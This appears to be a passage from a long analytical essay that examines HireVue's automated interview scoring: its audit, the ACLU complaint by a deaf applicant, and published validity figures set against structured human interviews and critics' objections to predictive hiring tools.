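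HireVue deserves credit for choosing a prominent critic of algorithms as its auditor, but the audit was narrow. It covered a pre-built test for graduates, so its findings can't be extended to HireVue's custom models, such as one trained on a hotel chain's call-centre staff. Readers also had to accept HireVue's terms before downloading the report, so Wang and colleagues said it was not a public audit.

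### A deaf applicant's complaint

On 19 March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed charges with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division against HireVue and one of its customers, the tax-software company Intuit, as the law firm Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* recounts. Comparing large groups' pass rates would probably miss the harm in this case.

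The complainant, D.K., is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked five tax seasons at Intuit, earned a bonus every year and helped lead a team of about 400 people. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to Seasonal Manager. In June 2024 Intuit sent her to a HireVue interview. She asked for captions typed by a person, and Intuit replied that the software had subtitles she could switch on. She found no such option, so she used her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August. A later email advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

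The ACLU alleged that D.K. could not reliably tell what the interviewer was asking. Its second allegation concerned the scoring. HireVue's software can transcribe speech and score the transcript, so a transcription error becomes an error in the applicant's answer. The ACLU cited research in which several speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. HireVue's move from analyzing faces to analyzing language had made the transcript more important.

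Intuit's own software had once marked D.K. down for straying from her customer scripts when she had followed them, because it misheard her. Intuit moved her to text chat. That was a different system, however, and the ACLU did not report any test of HireVue's transcription or produce a score for D.K.'s interview. She inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written the feedback.

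Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said they had no merit and that it gives applicants reasonable accommodations. HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring in this interview. If that is right, the second allegation is wrong, and this is another case of people confusing the recorded interview with the scoring. The allegation about captions would still apply, since a deaf applicant needs to know the questions whether a person or a program judges the answers.

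The 4/5 rule would do little to help deaf applicants even if the scoring was on. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers compare races, sexes and ethnic groups, but not deaf and hearing applicants. There are also too few deaf applicants to change a larger group's pass rate much. Suppose 1,000 women apply, four of them have a deaf accent, and the software fails all four because of it. If two of the four should have passed, the error lowers the women's pass rate by 0.2 percentage points. The de-biasing loop wouldn't catch the error either, because a vendor can't compare groups it hasn't recorded. Disability law instead protects applicants as individuals, by requiring an employer to make reasonable accommodations for a qualified applicant.

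No finding by either agency is publicly known. The EEOC ordered disparate-impact charges closed only if they had no other basis, and D.K.'s charge also rests on disability law and the refusal to provide captions. Her claim that the technology disadvantages Indigenous speakers is more likely to be dropped, because the ACLU framed it under Title VII as disparate impact. Colorado's agency can pursue the case under state law whatever the EEOC decides.

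## Can such assessments predict who will do a job well?

Narayanan made two claims about prediction in his 2019 talk. The stronger claim was that the 30-second video product produced what amounted to random numbers. The weaker claim was that AI does not predict any "social outcomes", including job performance, substantially better than a person who scores a few facts by hand. He called the weaker claim falsifiable and said he would change his mind if contrary evidence emerged. If the video product predicts job performance better than chance, the stronger claim is false, but the product may still do no better than a short checklist.

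### Evidence from outside hiring

Narayanan's main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, a research contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. The organisers gave contestants about 13,000 facts per family, gathered over years of interviews and home visits, and held back some of the outcomes to test the predictions. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries hardly beat a simple formula with four variables, and they fell short of the 0.5 to 0.8 that Narayanan says most people seem to expect.

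His second case was COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It uses 137 facts about each person and is right 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of prior offences is right 67% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the two are about equally accurate.

Neither case concerns hiring, and the analogy is loose. A call-centre applicant who explains something clearly in an interview is already doing a bit of the job, and the employer can check the result within months. A survey of a family is never that close to what it is supposed to predict. But a sales agent's results also depend on the manager, the territory and the economy, and an interview reveals none of these. The two cases are a good reason for low expectations, but they don't show how low those expectations should be. They also support only the weaker claim,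 since both COMPAS and the two-fact formula beat chance.

Narayanan repeated the strong claim in a later talk at MIT. According to Murray's *How to spot real value in AI*, he pointed to what sound like the Bavarian broadcaster's tests of Retorio's software. Those tests show that the software's scores are unstable, which is a serious fault, but unstable scores can still carry some information. Finding out whether HireVue's scores do requires comparing them with how people performed at work.

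### What an AUC of 0.68 means

HireVue published such comparisons in October 2021. The four authors of the white paper, Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021), in *HireVue's Assessment Science*, all worked for the company. They gave six examples:

| Job | What the score predicted | People | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | safe behaviour | 710 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Call-centre reservation agents | sales | 404 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
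| Retail sales associates | staying one year | 696 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Technology sales representatives | sales | 380 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendants | hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Tutors | clients' ratings | 6,345 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen good performer above a randomly chosen poor one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC of 0.68 means that if we randomly pair retail associates who stayed a year with ones who left, the one who stayed has the higher score in 68 of 100 pairs. If half the applicants would stay and the scores follow bell curves, an employer who hires the top-scoring half gets about 63 stayers per 100 hires, so an AUC of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of hiring decisions would be right.

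The highest AUC, 0.81, measures how well the software predicted whom the airline would hire, not how well those people did the job. If the airline's recruiters chose badly, a model that accurately predicted their choices would still get a high AUC. The highest AUC for predicting anything that happened on the job is 0.75.

One of HireVue's example models used 13,335 features of applicants' answers. With that many inputs and a sample as small as 380 employees, a model can match past sales by coincidence. Leutner and colleagues said that HireVue controls for this with cross-validation, which means testing a model on people who weren't in its training data. But it isn't clear from their table whether its figures come from such tests.

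Wang and colleagues objected to the white paper's statement that an AUC above 0.60 separates two groups "fairly well", because HireVue gave no reason for that threshold. They also cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for which its maker, Epic, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 and outside researchers later measured 0.63. Nobody outside HireVue has published a similar check on the figures in the table.

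### A correlation of 0.24

The best public evidence came later. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 2024) tested HireVue's newer scoring models, which use only the applicant's words and learn to grade them as trained people would. Four of its five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth was at Utah State University.

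HireVue hired 30 people to grade recorded answers from 1 to 5 on competencies such as adaptability and problem solving. At least two of them graded each answer. The software's scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human grades.

Next the researchers applied the finished models at five employers and compared the scores with employees' job performance. They had not fitted the models to these employees' results, so this is a fairer test than the white paper's. The correlations ranged from 0.20 for maintenance workers, whose supervisors rated them, to 0.27 for insurance sales agents, whose performance was measured by revenue against marketing costs. The weighted average correlation across all 1,124 people was 0.24.

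Suppose 200 people apply and half of them would succeed in the job. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the share of successes in the top-scoring half is

1/2 + arcsin(0.24)/π ≈ 0.58.

| | Would succeed | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring 100 | 58 | 42 |
| Bottom-scoring 100 | 42 | 58 |

For every hundred people it hires, the employer gets eight more good workers than it would by choosing at random, and it turns away 42 people who would have done well. An employer that hires only the top fifth gets about 63 good workers per hundred hired. That improvement is useful to a company that hires thousands of people a year, but it is far from "superhuman precision". A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to an R², the measure used in the Fragile Families contest, of about 0.06.

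These results are enough to reject the strong claim for this product. Each of the five correlations was statistically significant at the 1% level, and if the test were useless, it would take roughly a thousand studies to get five such positive results by luck. But the researchers did not register their plans in advance or explain why they used these five employers, so HireVue could have picked flattering cases, and the true average may be lower than 0.24.

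Four of the five jobs were in call centres, where talking well is most of the work. The software's communication scores correlated more strongly with its scores for the other competencies (0.74) than with the human grades for communication. So the 15 competency scores may largely measure one ability, explaining yourself clearly. If so, they would be more useful to a call centre than to a repair shop.

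Applicants' scores also change when they apply again. Their two scores for the same competency correlated at 0.72 on average. If the pass mark were set so that half of applicants passed, about one in four of those who passed on a single competency would fail the second time. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a standard of at least 0.90 for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Liff and colleagues cite lower correlations for human interviewers, of 0.26 to 0.30, but those interviews were a year apart, while the HireVue interviews were 44 days apart on average.

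### Would a person do better?

For comparison, Liff and colleagues used a 2022 review of structured interviews by Paul Sackett and others. In these interviews, trained people ask every applicant the same questions and grade the answers on a set scale. The average correlation with job performance was 0.32, which by the same arithmetic gives 60 good workers per hundred instead of 58.

Both figures are uncorrected. Employers know only how the people they hired turned out, and this narrower range of people tends to make a test look less predictive than it is, as do unreliable performance ratings. Researchers often correct for these effects by adjusting correlations upwards, so corrected and uncorrected figures cannot be meaningfully compared. HireVue's white paper quotes 0.63 for a mental ability test combined with a structured interview, but that figure is corrected, and Sackett's review argued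 that earlier researchers had corrected too much. The white paper also lists 0.42 to 0.57 for cognitive ability and 0.08 to 0.23 for conscientiousness, without stating whether these are corrected. If the ability figures are roughly right, an ordinary cognitive ability test predicts performance better than the interview software does.

HireVue had claimed to be "measurably more accurate" than human evaluators. Its own study suggests that trained interviewers are slightly more accurate. The comparison is inconclusive, because no human raters graded the applicants at those five employers and the two averages come from different jobs.

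But few employers would hold a structured interview with everyone who applies. Liff and colleagues calculate that grading 25,000 video interviews by hand would take 12,500 hours. The realistic alternative is a recruiter skimming résumés or making quick phone calls, which may well do worse than 0.24. Inzlicht's main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, is that critics should compare AI with interviewers who go by intuition instead of with perfection, because those interviewers predict performance less well than algorithms that use structured data. He also points out that applicants game human interviewers, giving the example of a friend with perfect eyesight who wore fake glasses to a job interview to look smarter.

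Narayanan had already conceded much of this. He wrote in a note in his slides, which he left out of the talk, that simple formulas often predict better than experts with years of training. People are "noisy", meaning that they judge the same case differently on different days, and a formula removes the noise. He argues that this favours simple formulas, which an applicant can read and dispute, over software that nobody outside the company can inspect. Inzlicht's own example of a good algorithm fits that argument rather well. He suggests scoring graduate applicants out of ten on grades, research experience and so on, then adding up the scores with fixed weights, which a department could do by hand.

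Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard when nobody can predict success well. Inzlicht replies that a minimum standard already assumes some ability to predict. He is right, but a rough test can be good enough to screen out hopeless applicants and still too weak to rank the rest. At a correlation of 0.24, the employer in the example would make eight fewer good hires per hundred with a lottery. Whether that is too many to lose depends on the job and on how much the employer values giving all qualified applicants the same chance.

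A proper test of Narayanan's weaker claim would require scoring the same applicants with HireVue's software and with a short checklist, then comparing how well each score predicts their job performance. Until then, the claim is well supported, because the software has not outperformed people using a rating scale, which is a form of manual scoring.

### The seven objections

Wang and colleagues raised seven objections to predictive optimization, only one of which concerns accuracy. They concluded that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can answer all seven.

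| Objection | As applied to HireVue | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions can lead to bad decisions | The best individual sellers may be rude to customers or unhelpful to colleagues | General reasoning |
| The measure is a poor proxy | Sales, retention or client ratings stand in for good work | HireVue's measures, and research on other workplaces |
| Training data don't match applicants | Custom models learn from people the employer has already hired | HireVue's own description |
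| Accuracy is limited | An AUC as low as 0.68 | HireVue's own figures |
| Groups fare differently | A test can satisfy the 4/5 rule and still favour one group | HireVue's stated standard, and general reasoning |
| Applicants can't contest a score | They don't learn the criteria | The Washington Post's reporting |
| Applicants game the system | They use fancy words or rearrange the background | Applicants' behaviour, and a test of another product |

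The objection that applicants can't contest their scores is the best supported, and it would still apply if the assessments were more accurate. If 42 of every 100 rejected applicants would have done the job well, it matters a good deal that none of them can find out why they failed.

The evidence that applicants can game these assessments is weaker than Wang and colleagues' rating suggests. They rated it "concrete" partly because of a report, again of the Retorio experiment, that glasses and a bookshelf raised automated interview scores. By 2023, when they published, HireVue had stopped scoring faces in new assessments, and a bookshelf can't affect a score based only on a transcript. Applicants do try using fancy words, but Wang and colleagues left open whether this raises their scores.

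The objection about training data is reasonable for HireVue's custom models, because a company that has hired mostly one kind of person has few examples of how anyone else would do the job. HireVue trained its newer models on answers from real applicants to many employers, which removes part of the problem. Nobody has measured how much the mismatch between training data and applicants reduces accuracy in either case.

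HireVue has published one example of what its bias correction does. According to Leutner and colleagues, the correction raised the ratio of women's to men's pass rates from 0.76 to 0.93, while the model's correlation with human grades fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. Those grades don't directly measure job performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, found a less obvious drawback of trying to reduce group differences. An algorithm that isn't given applicants' race, but is penalized for unequal results, does better if it infers race from the other data. It then tends to mark down minority applicants who resemble the majority, and these may be the strongest minority candidates. The proof concerns flexible, nonlinear algorithms, so it is a warning for HireVue but doesn't directly apply to the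 linear models in the company's 2024 study.

HireVue's newer product may also fall outside the paper's scope. Wang and colleagues exclude software that imitates human judgement, such as automated essay grading, because it doesn't forecast anything. HireVue's newer models do much the same thing, grading answers as trained raters would. In his talk, Narayanan put essay grading in the group he called imperfect but improving. But employers still use HireVue's grades to guess who will do well, so the objections about accuracy and contesting a score apply to the newer product too.

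### Faces, words and language models

All of the 2024 evidence concerns what applicants say. HireVue has never published a comparison of how well its scores predict later job performance with and without facial data, so there is no public test of the product that made the company notorious. Liff and colleagues themselves wrote that facial and vocal measures would need a substantial body of evidence before anyone used them in hiring.

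Other studies address the question indirectly. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are automated video interviews smart enough?*, used mock video interviews to estimate people's cognitive ability. Words predicted it best, and adding voice and facial behaviour gave no improvement. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020), which is closer to real hiring, describes software that scored applicants for an engineering job at three companies in India and China. At two of them, staff interviewed the applicants separately, and the software's scores for positive emotion barely correlated with who got hired (0.10 and 0.12). At the third, staff judged the same videos that the software had scored, and the correlation was 0.45. Cheerfulness on camera seems to impress people who judge applicants from video. The researchers left job performance to future work.

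Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now make it much easier to score what applicants say, but they don't automatically solve the problem of telling one ability from another. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to 12 questions, and a language model graded the answers on four competencies. The grades for the different competencies again correlated substantially with one another.

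*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports more encouraging results for résumés. When one candidate was clearly better qualified, most models picked the right one more than 95% of the time. When the two were close, many models were right less than 90% of the time. Newer and larger models did better. The study calls this "criterion validity", but it uses the term to mean recognising the better résumé, and it did not measure how well candidates did the job.

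*When AI Should Not Decide* (November 2026) warns against treating agreement with human raters as proof that a recommendation is justified. It also distinguishes failing to show a skill from showing a lack of it. An applicant who gives a thin answer about handling complaints may be bad at handling them, or may have thought of a poor example. A single score does not distinguish between these cases, and a recorded interview includes no follow-up questions.

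None of these studies followed people into a job. Better language models will probably grade answers more like expert interviewers, which could close the gap between 0.24 and 0.32. Going far beyond 0.32 would require information that the answers may not contain.
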